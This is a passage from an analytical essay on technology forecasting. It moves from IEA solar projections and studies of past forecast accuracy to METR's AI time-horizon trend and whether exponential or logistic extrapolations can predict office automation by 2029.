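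Starting from 97 GW in 2017, growth of 27% a year gives about 199 GW in 2020, but the world installed only 138 GW that year. For 2025 it gives 656 GW, close to the IEA's own count of 634 GW. Over the eight years, then, installations grew almost as fast as the rate the IEA had presented as implausible. China alone added nearly 370 GW in 2025, more than five times what the IEA thought all five of those policy goals required.

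For 2026, the same calculation gives more than 830 GW, but the world will probably install about 550 GW. The IEA was right that the growth would not continue uninterrupted to 2030, but it badly underestimated how much growth would come first. Someone who rejected the trend in 2018 because it had to end at some point would have failed to predict a more than sixfold increase in annual installations.

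### Other forecasters and the study of past Outlooks

Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer of LUT University in Finland studied all the Outlooks from 1993 to 2022 and summarised the results in a column for pv magazine. They found that the IEA's projections of total energy demand, which changes slowly, were largely accurate, but that it greatly underestimated renewable electricity, especially solar, which kept doubling. General incompetence is therefore unlikely to explain the underestimates.

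The study also covers scenarios that start from a climate goal and ask what would be needed to reach it, so an assumption that current policies continue can't explain low figures in them. In the net-zero scenario of the 2022 Outlook, annual solar installations peak at 657 GW in 2040, barely above what the world installed in 2025. This suggests that the IEA underestimated solar growth even when it assumed a very large expansion, although the scenario could still be right because there are other ways to cut emissions. Lopez and his colleagues have their own leanings. They argue for an energy system that runs entirely on renewables and expect annual installations to reach 1,000 GW before 2030, far above most current forecasts.

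Solar's supporters also underestimated its growth, so hostility to renewables can't explain the low forecasts. *Solar Generation* (2001), a scenario from Greenpeace and the European solar industry, projected 207 GW by 2020, which was more than eleven times the IEA's figure but only about a quarter of the actual total. Twenty years later, SolarPower Europe's *Solar continues to break installation records* projected 1,800 GW by 2025, or 2,100 GW under the best conditions, and the world reached 2,800 GW. Forecasters of all kinds seem to have found the numbers from a simple extrapolation too strange to publish.

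Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for extrapolating technology trends, did publish such extrapolations. According to Fortune (2020), his forecasts from more than a decade earlier implied either 448 GW in 2019 or 1,120 GW in 2020, depending on the base year. The actual totals were about 633 and 770 GW, so he was 29% too low or 45% too high. That is a wide range, but world capacity was only 7 to 15 GW when he made the forecasts, and the IEA's 2000 projection was off by a factor of 43. We can't infer from this one success how often such extrapolations fail, and forecasters have overestimated the growth of many other technologies.

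### Whether recent projections are still too low

For 2026, at least, the familiar flat forecast came close to being right. *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (Øvrebø, 2026) reports that the IEA expects new solar installations to fall to 547 GW, the first decline in more than a decade, and that the research company BloombergNEF expects 556 GW. Cremieux notes that a simple trend rule would have given 772 GW for 2026, so the 600 GW in the new Outlook is closer to both estimates.

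China is the main reason. In 2025 it began to replace fixed prices for solar power with compulsory auctions, and developers rushed to finish their projects before the change. Installations then fell by 55% in the first nine months of 2026, according to EFE's *La capacidad de renovables subirá un 57 % entre 2026-2031* (2026). pv magazine's *Global solar installations face first annual decline in eight years* (2026) reports that the analytics firm GlobalData blames policy changes in a few large markets and sees no weakness in solar itself. This may be right, but it also means the IEA had good reason to pay attention to policy.

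Forecasters can also be too optimistic about solar. In early 2025, BloombergNEF expected 753 GW of installations in 2026, according to pv magazine's *BloombergNEF forecasts 584 GW of solar installations in 2026* (2026). That is 35% more than its latest estimate.

It is uncertain whether the IEA's longer-term projections are still too low. *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026) reports that the agency expects 3,600 GW of solar additions between 2026 and 2031, about 600 GW a year. For 2030, the IEA expects 632 GW and BloombergNEF expects 658. Cremieux's model gives 780 to 940 GW for that year, with a one-in-five chance that additions are no higher than 600. His method would have halved the IEA's past errors but still missed by 21% on average, so his range is better than a forecast of constant annual additions but not reliable enough to show whether the IEA's projections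 are too low.

Cremieux also tested whether forecasters could have predicted where solar's growth would level off. He fitted S-curves to solar's share of electricity in different countries, using only the data available at the time. The estimated ceiling was 6% in 2015, 9% in 2020 and 22% in 2026, and each time the leading country had already passed it. Adding such a ceiling to the trend would have made ten-year forecasts four to seven times worse, so a forecaster who is certain that growth will end can still do better by leaving the ceiling out of the model.

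### How far the comparison with AI holds

Solar power's record of outgrowing forecasts is a good reason not to dismiss a trend in AI only because its consequences look absurd or because respected institutions expect it to flatten. Using solar as a model for cognitive automation would require AI to share the conditions that kept solar growing, and it shares them only in part.

By 2018, solar forecasters had many years of measured growth to draw on. Solar statistics count panels that have been bought and installed, so extending the trend gives a forecast of use. The best-known AI trends are shorter and measure performance on tests. They bear on claim A, that AI can do most computer-based tasks, and much less directly on claim B, that firms will hand over a large share of those tasks. The closest equivalent to the solar statistics would be a long series showing how many hours of office work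 AI has taken over.

Solar panels also became cheaper as factories made more of them. AI shares some of this advantage. A developer can copy a trained model at almost no cost and spread the expense of training over many customers, although each use still takes chips and electricity. But solar only had to become cheaper, because a panel from 2025 does the same job as one from 2005. Forecasts that AI will do most office work by 2029 require it to do work that it can't yet do well.

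Finally, people could use solar power without changing how they worked. A lathe runs the same whether its electricity comes from solar panels or coal. AI has a similar advantage as an assistant, because anyone can type a request and correct the answer. Handing over whole tasks is harder. A law firm that lets AI draft its contracts has to decide who checks them and how junior lawyers will learn the trade.

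Solar is losing this advantage as its share grows. According to BloombergNEF, several large markets are approaching saturation, and operators there have to switch panels off for more hours to protect the grid and sell the remaining power at lower prices. The IEA had warned of falling midday prices years earlier. Batteries and new power lines can help, but building them means changing the system around the panels. Solar supplied only a little over 8% of the world's electricity in 2025, although its share is above a quarter in some countries, such as Hungary. Claim B requires AI to do a quarter of today's office work across a whole economy by the end of 2029, so firms would probably have to make many similar changes around AI within three years.

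## How often technology forecasts have been right

Solar power became a standard example of underestimated growth because it kept growing. If it had levelled off at 18 gigawatts, the IEA's forecast from 2000 would have been correct and people would have little reason to mention it. Most stories about experts who dismissed a new technology are told because the technology later succeeded, so a collection of them leaves out nearly all the cases in which the doubters were right. To learn how often forecasts come true, researchers have to choose them by a rule that doesn't depend on the outcome and then score every one.

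### Forecasts that were too high

Some of the missing cases are in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. Kahn was a prominent military strategist who co-founded the Hudson Institute, a research organisation, and the book made him the best-known futurologist of his time. *The Year 2000* lists a hundred technical innovations that he and Wiener considered "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century".

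Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, quotes the forecasts that later judges rated worst. One was "human hibernation for relatively extensive periods (months to years)", which doctors still can't induce. Another was "the use of nuclear explosives for excavation and mining", which no country was doing by 2000. A third was "inexpensive and reasonably effective" ground-based defence against ballistic missiles, which was still expensive and unreliable in 2000.

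*The future is not what it used to be* (Kay, 1998) also lists ocean mining, undersea colonies and automated department stores among the predictions that had not come true. The stores are the most relevant to office work. Kay writes that they were technically feasible by 1998, "but we don't want them". In terms of claims A and B, the technology could do the job, but businesses didn't give it the job.

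These examples are also selective, since most of them come from the bottom of a ranking. Someone could pick many like them to argue that forecasters exaggerate, or many like solar power to argue the opposite, so the score for the whole list is more informative.

### Scores for whole lists

For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Albright had eight experts rate all hundred innovations. According to Muehlhauser, the scale ran from 1 (most accurate) to 5 (least accurate), and a forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or better. About 45% of the forecasts met that standard.

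Kahn and Wiener had apparently expected twice as many. They wrote that a responsible person could argue for the "great likelihood" of each innovation, and that they themselves would probably agree in 90–95% of cases. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the hundred to come true. He supports this reading with their second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". Odds between 1:5 and 5:1 are probabilities of 17% to 83%, so the innovations on the main list should all have been above 83%. Kahn and Wiener also said, much as the IEA did of its scenarios, that they weren't trying to predict anything in particular, but that is hard to accept given the odds they gave.

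The Tauri Group, a consultancy, scored much larger sets of forecasts for the US Department of Defense. It used a timing rule instead of a panel's general impression. A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's time span on either side of the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

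*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) reports the results of the first round, which covered about 300 forecasts. About 38–39% of forecasts looking up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with only 14% of those looking further ahead. Of the nine characteristics that Fye and colleagues examined, only the forecasting method and how far ahead the forecast looked made a statistically significant difference to accuracy.

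Carie Mullins, one of the co-authors, expanded the set of forecasts in 2012. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) reports that her team extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could check 1,055 of them. Short-term forecasts were again more accurate, and six of the eight forecasting methods did better than random guessing. The same article reports that experts were good at predicting which events would happen, but forecasts based on numerical trends were more accurate about when. If that applies to AI, the heads of AI companies may be more reliable about what is coming than about its timing.

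A later study, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), examined forecasts of ten years or more, including some about population, the economy and the environment. Of the 435 forecasts that Mullins's team could check, 152 (35%) succeeded. For technology, 47 of 128 (37%) did. Forecasts based on numerical trends succeeded 48% of the time, and those based on expert opinion 16%. This gap is weaker evidence against expert opinion than it looks, because almost all of the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND report. Some of that report's predictions were also odd. For example, it predicted that the military would have a light, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984, although soldiers had been using the bazooka since 1942.

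Long forecasts did no worse than shorter ones in the 2018 study, with success rates of 34% at ten years and 36% beyond twenty. But the timing rule allows an error of three years either way for a ten-year forecast and nine for a thirty-year forecast, so similar success rates mean that the errors in years grew with the length of the forecast. Under the same rule, a forecast made in December 2026 for December 2029 would have to come true within about 11 months of that date to count as a success.

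In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) found a much better record. They took 81 predictions about ground warfare in 2020 from five 1990s sources, including a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the predictions, giving partial credit for partial success, and the average score was 0.76.

The scoring rule probably explains much of this. A prediction counted as entirely true if, in any technologically developed country, a tested prototype existed, the system was for sale or an army was using it experimentally. Kott and Perconti chose this rule because armies often adopt a weapon only when they need it. The rule is reasonable for planning research, but it doesn't measure adoption. They also deleted the forecasters' caveats, which made the test somewhat harder. When they asked only whether a prediction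 had pointed to a promising area of research, the score rose to 89%.

An older study, *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976), found less success. It compared predictions by Americans with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Technical expertise hardly improved the accuracy of predictions.

| Study | Forecasts | What counted as right | Share right |
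|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | American predictions, 1890–1940 | Fulfilled or being fulfilled | Less than half |
| Albright | 100 innovations forecast in 1967 for 2000 | Average rating of 2 or better from eight judges | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 technology forecasts | Within 30% of the forecast's time span | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435 forecasts of ten years or more in six fields | Within 30% of the forecast's time span | 35% overall, 37% for technology |
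| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies forecast for 2020 | A working system exists somewhere | 76% (average score) |

The hit rates in this table can't be used directly as the probability of claim A or B. Under the timing rule, an event that arrives much too early counts as a failure, but claims A and B would still be true if AI got there early. The share of events that had happened by the end of the allowed period must therefore be higher than 38–39%. On the other hand, the lists mix bold predictions with safe ones, and AI taking over most office tasks within three years is a bold prediction.

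### Whether computing is easier to forecast

Forecasts about computing have been more accurate than most technology forecasts. In Albright's study, about 80% of forecasts about computers and communication were right, compared with less than half in every other field. Those the judges rated highest included "pervasive business use of computers" and direct satellite broadcasts to homes. In Kott and Perconti's study, forecasts about technologies that gather or process information had an average accuracy score of 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and armour. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but they couldn't tell why from their data.

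Albright's explanation, quoted by Kott and Perconti, is that computers and communication were already becoming steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, so forecasters had a trend to extend. This is plausible, and it would be a reason to put more trust in forecasts about AI, which also has measured trends. Kay observes that someone in 1966 who assumed change would continue at its past pace would have expected too much change in materials, transport, medicine and lifestyles, and too little only in electronics.

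However, the successful forecasts were mostly about what machines would do, and forecasts about the consequences have a worse record. Wise found that predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. In Mullins's study, only 17 of 91 forecasts about the economy succeeded, the worst result of any field. Claim A resembles the computing forecasts, but claim C, about jobs and output, belongs with the economic ones. Claim B falls somewhere between them, and success in predicting computers is weak evidence that anyone can predict how quickly law firms will reorganise their work.

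Mullins illustrates the difference with flying cars. Somebody had built one by 2010, so a forecast that they would exist by then came true, but a forecast that they would be common did not.

### Too early or too late

No study in the table reports whether forecasts with short deadlines more often predict events too early or too late. For technology forecasts in general, Fye and colleagues found that people were as likely to overestimate the time until an event as to underestimate it. Mullins found the same for long-term forecasts.

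This result is compatible with the idea that forecasters are usually too optimistic, though it seems to contradict it. Mullins calculates the error by subtracting the predicted date from the date the event happened, which leaves out forecasts of events that never happened, such as human hibernation. If early and late errors are equally common among events that did happen, then optimistic errors are more common among all the wrong forecasts.

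The studies also miss important technologies that nobody predicted, because they start from published predictions. Kott and Perconti consider this a far more serious limitation than the subjectivity of their judges. A list like Kahn and Wiener's is a particularly poor test for pessimism, because it contains only things that were expected to happen and can be wrong only if they don't.

Wise made the closest thing to a fair comparison between predictions of change and predictions that things would stay as they were, and found neither significantly more accurate. Kott and Perconti cite a forecasting project called TechCast, which predicts when technologies will reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries. For forecasts ten years ahead, TechCast reported typical errors of "+3/-1 years". If the plus sign stands for late arrival, as seems likely, adoption was more often slower than expected.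 But this is the project's own assessment, apparently based on expert opinion.

### How well measured trends predict costs

Many forecasts of rapid automation extend a trend line, so the track record of trend lines is more relevant than that of opinions. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested trend-line forecasts of the costs of 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium and beer. The researchers used hindcasting, fitting a formula to the data up to an earlier year and comparing its predictions with the costs that followed.

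Nagy and colleagues compared several formulas for forecasting technology costs. The experience curve, also known as Wright's law, ties cost to cumulative production. A generalised version of Moore's law makes cost fall exponentially with time, regardless of production. The experience curve gave the best forecasts, but the generalised Moore's law was nearly as accurate. A formula that combined the two fitted past data well but predicted so badly that they dropped it from the final comparison.

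The two laws perform alike because production usually grows exponentially as well. If cost falls at rate m and cumulative production grows at rate g,

c(t) = c₀ · e^(−mt) and x(t) = x₀ · e^(gt)

then eliminating time gives

c = c₀ · (x/x₀)^(−m/g)

which is the experience curve with b = m/g. With m = 0.10 and g = 0.30 per year, b is about 0.33 and each doubling of production lowers the cost by about 21%. Someone who sees only these data can't tell whether production or the passage of time is bringing the cost down. The laws give different forecasts only when production stops growing at its usual rate, and the database contains few such cases.

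*How well do experience curves predict technological progress? (2017)* also found only a slight advantage for the experience curve. In the vast majority of cases, the two methods missed in the same direction and by a similar amount, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation of a forecast.

Nagy and colleagues found that many technologies improve exponentially, though more slowly than computers do. Their data contradict Bill Gates, whom they quote as saying that exponential improvement "is rare" outside computing. An exponential trend in AI would therefore be unusual only for its speed.

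The database includes only technologies with at least ten consecutive years of cost and production data. Technologies that failed early have no such record, so the result applies to products that people were already making and buying. It also concerns the cost of units that stay roughly the same over time. The price of processing a page of text is one such cost for AI, but claim A depends mostly on whether AI will be able to do tasks it can't do yet.

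Extending trends can also go badly when forecasters use them to predict how a technology will affect the world. Ray Kurzweil's extrapolations for solar power came fairly close, but Luu, a blogger who graded the predictions of several well-known futurists, put Kurzweil's overall accuracy at 7%. Luu attributes this partly to the belief that exponential progress must continue and partly to a habit of rounding facts in an optimistic direction. Kurzweil's record doesn't contradict the good results for numerical trends, because a trend in computing costs may hold for decades without showing what people will do with the computers.

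### How often trends suddenly jump

A trend can also speed up suddenly. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the research group last substantially updated in 2020, looked for such jumps in 38 historical trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. It measured each jump by how many extra years of progress, at the old rate, it represented. For example, if a quantity that has been rising by two units a year goes from 600 to 800 in five years, it has made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

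In the survey, a jump counts as large if it is worth at least a hundred years, and robust if it clearly departs from any plausible continuation of the trend. Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one jump of more than ten years, and 12 had at least one that was both large and robust. All of the large, robust jumps came from only ten events, including the first transatlantic telegraph, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and the first nuclear weapons.

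These shares are too high to apply to technology in general because the researchers were looking for jumps. AI Impacts (2019) started from around ninety suggestions of possible jumps, many of them answers to questions on Facebook and Quora, and describes its result as a loose upper bound.

Even with this selection, several famous breakthroughs were ordinary points on a trend. The rating of the best chess programs rose smoothly from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet, the neural network whose success in a 2012 image-recognition contest drew wide attention to the field, was less than ten years ahead of the previous trend, although that trend was only two years long. Penicillin did not cause a sudden drop in American deaths from syphilis.

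Jumps were most common in single features of a product, such as the size of a ship, and less common in measures of how well it did its job. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives examples. Nuclear weapons represented roughly 7,000 years' worth of progress in explosive energy per unit of weight, but they weren't clearly a cheaper way to blow things up. The 1858 transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words. It was a large advance for short messages, but a ship was faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words, and the cable failed within weeks. An AI model could likewise improve sharply on one benchmark without becoming much more useful in an office.

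The steamship *Great Eastern* (1858) suggests that faster-than-exponential growth can end abruptly, though one ship can't establish a rule. It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it roughly 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend. But British warships had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, which pointed to arbitrarily large ships in the late 1860s, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. The ship ran at a loss for years, and apparently nobody built a larger one for four decades. Grace wonders whether shipbuilders had followed the curve until they hit a limit that nobody had encountered before.

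### What base rate to use

The success rate these studies suggest for Suleyman's prediction depends heavily on how it is classified. It is a dated technology forecast, and 38–39% of those succeeded under the timing rule. It is also a computing forecast, and Albright's figure for those is about 80%. If we read it as a forecast about jobs, as Fortune did, Mullins's results for the economy suggest less than 20%. Each classification is defensible, which is a good reason to estimate claims A, B and C separately.

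We could also ask how often the events themselves occur, regardless of who forecast them. None of these studies counts how often a measured trend continues for three years. They measure the size of forecasting errors, and a count would need a rule for how far a trend can drift and still be considered continuing. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) models the costs of 53 technologies as a random walk with drift, in which the average rate of improvement persists but random disturbances accumulate. The model described past forecasting errors well, which makes continuation a sensible central forecast but doesn't give the probability that growth will stay close to its old rate.

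How accurate a forecast looks also depends on the period chosen. Annual solar installations grew by only about 13% a year from 2017 to 2020 and then by about 36% a year until 2025. A 2017 forecast that extended the earlier trend of 27% a year would have been much too high for 2020 but nearly right for 2025.

AI Impacts gives a rate for sudden jumps, but the rate depends heavily on how the jumps are counted. There were 0.001 large, robust jumps per trend per year, which implies a 0.3% chance of one in three years. Counted by data point, 1.4% of new points were large, robust jumps. That implies a three-year chance of about 4% for a trend with one new point a year and 40% for a trend with one new point a month. The 40% figure is absurd as a forecast, because publishing results more often doesn't make progress more erratic. The yearly rate is too low, because some of the trends include thousands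 of years in which technology changed very slowly.

Grace saw one or more fairly abrupt changes of pace in 15 of the 38 trends, which is the nearest count to how often a trend's growth rate at least doubles within three years. One clear example is book production in Western Europe, whose doubling time fell from 104 to 43 years after the invention of the printing press, a 2.4-fold rise in growth rate. But Grace made the count "at a glance", and it doesn't measure how often such changes happen in a three-year period.

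If the trends cover a hundred years each on average, there were 15 changes in 3,800 years of data, which is very roughly 0.4% a year, or 1.2% in three years. If they average only thirty years, the three-year figure is about 4%. The true rate could be higher, because a trend that sped up twice is counted only once, or lower, because the researchers were looking for unusual trends. Either way, a sharp acceleration in any particular three years has been uncommon, and someone who expects one in AI needs specific evidence for it.

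Such evidence might include a recent jump. In 14 of the 15 trends, at least one sharp change in the growth rate coincided with a jump, so a jump may signal faster progress ahead. After the discoveries of high-temperature superconductors in 1986 and 1987, for example, the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41. Grace warns that the pattern needs checking before anyone relies on it.

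None of these studies counts how often a general technology has transformed work within three years, and such a count would be hard to make because it would depend on the starting date chosen. Working habits took about 20 years to change much after the first personal computers appeared. But office work changed fastest during some three-year period within those 20 years, and people who expect rapid automation think that AI is now entering such a period.

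Even a careful count would leave a wide range of estimates, because there have been few general technologies. Suppose a historian found ten and none had transformed work within three years of becoming widely available. A standard rule for small samples, which adds one success and one failure to the record, would put the chance that the next one does so at 1 in 12, or about 8%. With thirty such cases, it would be about 3%. Such low percentages are a reason to doubt near-certainty about claim B, but good evidence that firms are already handing over work to AI quickly could outweigh them.

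## How far a growth trend can be extrapolated

People who expect fast automation can cite a measured trend specific to AI. METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, estimates a time horizon for each new AI model, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Time horizons have been doubling every few months. If this continues until 2029, AI will be able to handle software projects that take a person several months, so the forecast depends heavily on how far the trend can safely be extrapolated.

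### The argument for extending the line

Julian Schrittwieser, an Anthropic researcher who previously worked on the game-playing programs AlphaGo Zero and MuZero, argued for extrapolation in a September 2025 essay, "Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again". He compared the AI debate to the first weeks of Covid-19, when the growth in cases already suggested a pandemic was coming but most politicians and journalists still treated it as a remote possibility.

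His argument needs three premises. The first is that the growth is real, for which he relied on METR's finding that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The second is that such tests measure something useful at work. For this he cited GDPval, an OpenAI test in which experts from 44 occupations compare AI's work with professionals' work without knowing which is which. The best model was already close to the professionals. The third is that a trend that has held for years and across many fields is unlikely to stop suddenly.

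He concluded that AI models could work on their own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026, that at least one would match human experts in many industries by the end of that year, and that models would often outperform experts by the end of 2027. In the podcast episode *Are We Misreading the AI Exponential?*, he discussed a faster trend, in which the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every three to four months.

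The eight-hour forecast did not depend on acceleration. According to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 could do tasks of about three hours when it came out in August 2025. If that length doubled every seven months, it would reach eight hours in about ten months, in June 2026. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, was 12 hours. On METR's measure the forecast came true early, although the uncertainty range for that model runs from 5 to 66 hours. The measure requires a model to succeed only half the time, and few employers would consider that enough for a full day of unsupervised work.

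### The trillion-pound baby

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry's claims, thinks such extrapolations commit what he calls the "trillion pound baby fallacy". In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (Marcus, 2026), he points out that a baby may double its weight in its first four months but won't keep doubling at that rate. A seven-pound baby that did would pass a trillion pounds at age 12.

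The comparison is an objection to the premise that the trend will continue. Marcus lists several things that could end it. Energy or chips could run short. Companies may be improving their models mainly on the kind of work in the tests. Much of the recent progress may come from tools that check code and mathematics automatically, and these could be less helpful where correct answers are harder to define precisely.

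Marcus is right that the doubling has to end, but the growth of solar power had to end too, and people who relied on that fact in 2018 missed a sixfold increase. The baby example is persuasive because we have seen many babies grow up and know roughly when their growth slows, but nobody has seen a mature AI industry. A three-year forecast depends on whether the trend will last for another five doublings, if each takes seven months, or another nine, if each takes four. Marcus's list has no dates, so it is a reason to be less confident in the forecast, but it can't be used to work out how much to lower it.

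Marcus also questions whether the tests measure something useful, because METR counts success at 50% and takes its tasks from software development. The 50% threshold matters less than it seems to, since METR's chart for 80% success has the same general shape at a lower level, as Marcus himself notes. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), gives a horizon of about four hours at 80% for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026 that reached at least 16 hours at 50%. If that ratio of four stays the same, requiring 80% success delays every milestone by two doublings, or 8 to 14 months. Requiring 99% could delay them much longer, but there are no data at that level.

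The restriction to software is more serious. A trend in programming tasks could continue for years without showing whether AI can negotiate a lease.

Marcus also doubts that human working time is a good measure of difficulty. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis argued this in *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), where one example is a payment-processing task that took experts almost 24 hours. A reanalysis of 26 AI models' results on 228 tasks, in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), gives this doubt some statistical support. Tasks that took people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that took two minutes, but beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty therefore rose much less between 3 minutes and 30 than between 30 minutes and 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

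This makes some of the past growth less impressive. Nearly all of the rise from about 4 minutes (GPT-4, March 2023) to about 40 minutes (OpenAI's o1, December 2024) falls in the easy stretch. But the easy stretch can't explain the fastest part of the trend, because the rise from 40 minutes to 12 hours over the next 14 months falls outside it.

### Why early data cannot reveal the ceiling

If AI progress follows a logistic curve, one might hope to see the slowdown coming. But long before its midpoint m, the curve x(t) = K / (1 + e^(−g(t − m))) is almost identical to the exponential K · e^(g(t − m)). Dividing the exponential by the logistic curve shows how far a forecaster who extends the early trend will overshoot:

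exponential / logistic = 1 + e^(g(t − m)) = 1 / (1 − x/K)

If a quantity grows along a logistic curve, the exponential that matches its early growth is only 11% too high when the quantity reaches 10% of its ceiling. The exponential is twice the actual value at the midpoint and ten times the actual value at 90% of the ceiling.

The time between these points can be short. The factor e^(g(t − m)) rises from 1/9 to 1 between 10% of the ceiling and the midpoint. This ninefold rise is 3.2 doublings, which take about 13 months if the factor doubles every four months. Going from the midpoint to 90% takes another 13 months. A forecast could therefore be off by 11%, far too little to notice in estimates as uncertain as METR's, and then be off by a factor of ten about two years later.

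*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains why fitting a logistic curve instead of an exponential doesn't solve the problem of predicting where growth will level off. Early data contain a lot of information about the growth rate and very little about the ceiling. After the midpoint, this reverses. The logistic curve also assumes that the percentage growth rate falls linearly from the start as the quantity approaches its ceiling, which need not be true. Growth could stay fully exponential until halfway to the ceiling and only then begin to slow. Even perfect measurements from the first half would then fit a low ceiling and a high one equally well.

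In practice, these forecasts tend to underestimate how much growth remains. Sandberg and colleagues found that logistic fits to early data usually place the midpoint close to the date of the forecast and often put the ceiling at about twice the current level. In 1956, the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and others have kept predicting an imminent peak while production has continued to rise. A study from July 2020 used a logistic model to predict about 14 million Covid-19 infections worldwide, but by September 2021 the number of cases was at least ten times as high.

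The best way to judge how far a growth trend can continue is to know its ceiling from some other source. A share of office work can't exceed 100%, and no company's revenue can exceed the size of the world economy. The revenue limit is a good reason to be careful with a forecast, mentioned by Marcus, that Anthropic will earn $2 trillion in 2030. The length of a task has no such obvious limit.

A further difficulty for claim B, that firms will hand over a large share of office work, is that early adoption figures come from the most eager users. If more cautious firms behave differently, those figures cannot be used to predict when they will adopt.

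### A logistic curve for AI

METR fitted a straight line to the logarithm of models' time horizons against their release dates. The line accounted for 98% of the variation (R² = 0.98), and an exponential fitted much better than linear growth or a hyperbola. METR also tried a logistic curve, but rejected it after its midpoint came out far in the future. These results are good reasons to describe past growth as exponential, but they are weaker evidence about future growth, because a quantity that has risen from seconds to hours will usually give a high R² even if growth has begun to slow in the last few months.

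Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to METR's data and put its midpoint at 6 June 2025, which would mean growth had been slowing since then. The ICML machine-learning conference accepted it as a position paper under the firmer title *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Despite that title, Ge and colleagues call continued exponential growth plausible and say they want to show how fragile the forecasts are.

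Ge and colleagues' first result is also fragile. Their data covered 15 leading models, only three of which came out after the supposed midpoint. They also minimised errors in the time horizon itself instead of its logarithm. A half-hour error therefore counts the same for a model with a three-hour horizon as for one with a four-minute horizon, so the few newest models largely determine the curve. Sandberg and colleagues would expect this method to place the midpoint a few months before the end of the data even if growth were not slowing.

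Later models have contradicted this curve. A logistic curve levels off at twice its value at the midpoint. GPT-5, released two months after the fitted midpoint, had a horizon of about three hours, so the curve's ceiling can't be much above six hours. GPT-5.2 reached about six hours in December 2025, Claude Opus 4.6 about 12 in February 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview at least 16. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is too uncertain to rule out a six-hour ceiling by itself, but together these results make one very unlikely.

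Ge and colleagues also proposed a more interesting model with two curves. One stands for the base model, which learns from huge amounts of text, and the other for reasoning, the later training that teaches a model to work through a problem in steps before it answers. OpenAI released the first such reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. The time horizon h of a model released on date d is

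h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

where b and r are logistic curves for base ability and reasoning, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. For models without reasoning, r is zero. The fit puts the midpoint for base ability at 21 November 2024 and the midpoint for reasoning at 6 June 2026. On this account, reasoning took over just as base models were slowing down, which made progress look like one unbroken exponential.

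The two-curve model is harder to test because its projection stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off. Up to that date, both projections were too low. Doubling GPT-5's three-hour time horizon every seven months gives about nine hours in July 2026, but Opus 4.6 had probably passed that level in February. The model also implies a rough ceiling. If base ability had nearly stopped improving by mid-2026 and reasoning was halfway to its limit, the horizon could at most double from there, to under 20 hours.

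METR has since tested models on longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises press coverage of them. Some abilities were still improving exponentially in November 2026, although models did worse at tasks that need judgment than at coding. This is evidence against a plateau in coding, but it isn't conclusive, since the two projections had only about four months to diverge. Naam mentions an estimate that the best models can now handle tasks of 30 to 40 hours, which would exceed the rough ceiling. That estimate is extrapolated from Anthropic's internal capability index rather than measured directly.

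Even the measured growth rate depends on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, although no model had improved. At the new rate, a horizon grows about 17-fold in a year, compared with tenfold at the old one.

### How S-curves add up to a long exponential

A series of S-curves can produce exponential growth that lasts much longer than any one of them. Suppose each major advance in AI methods eventually makes the time horizon eight times as long, which is three doublings, and then yields no further gains. If such an advance arrives every 21 months, the horizon doubles every seven months on average, and if one arrives every 12 months, it doubles every four months. Someone who studies only one method will see its gains level off and may wrongly conclude that the whole trend is about to end.

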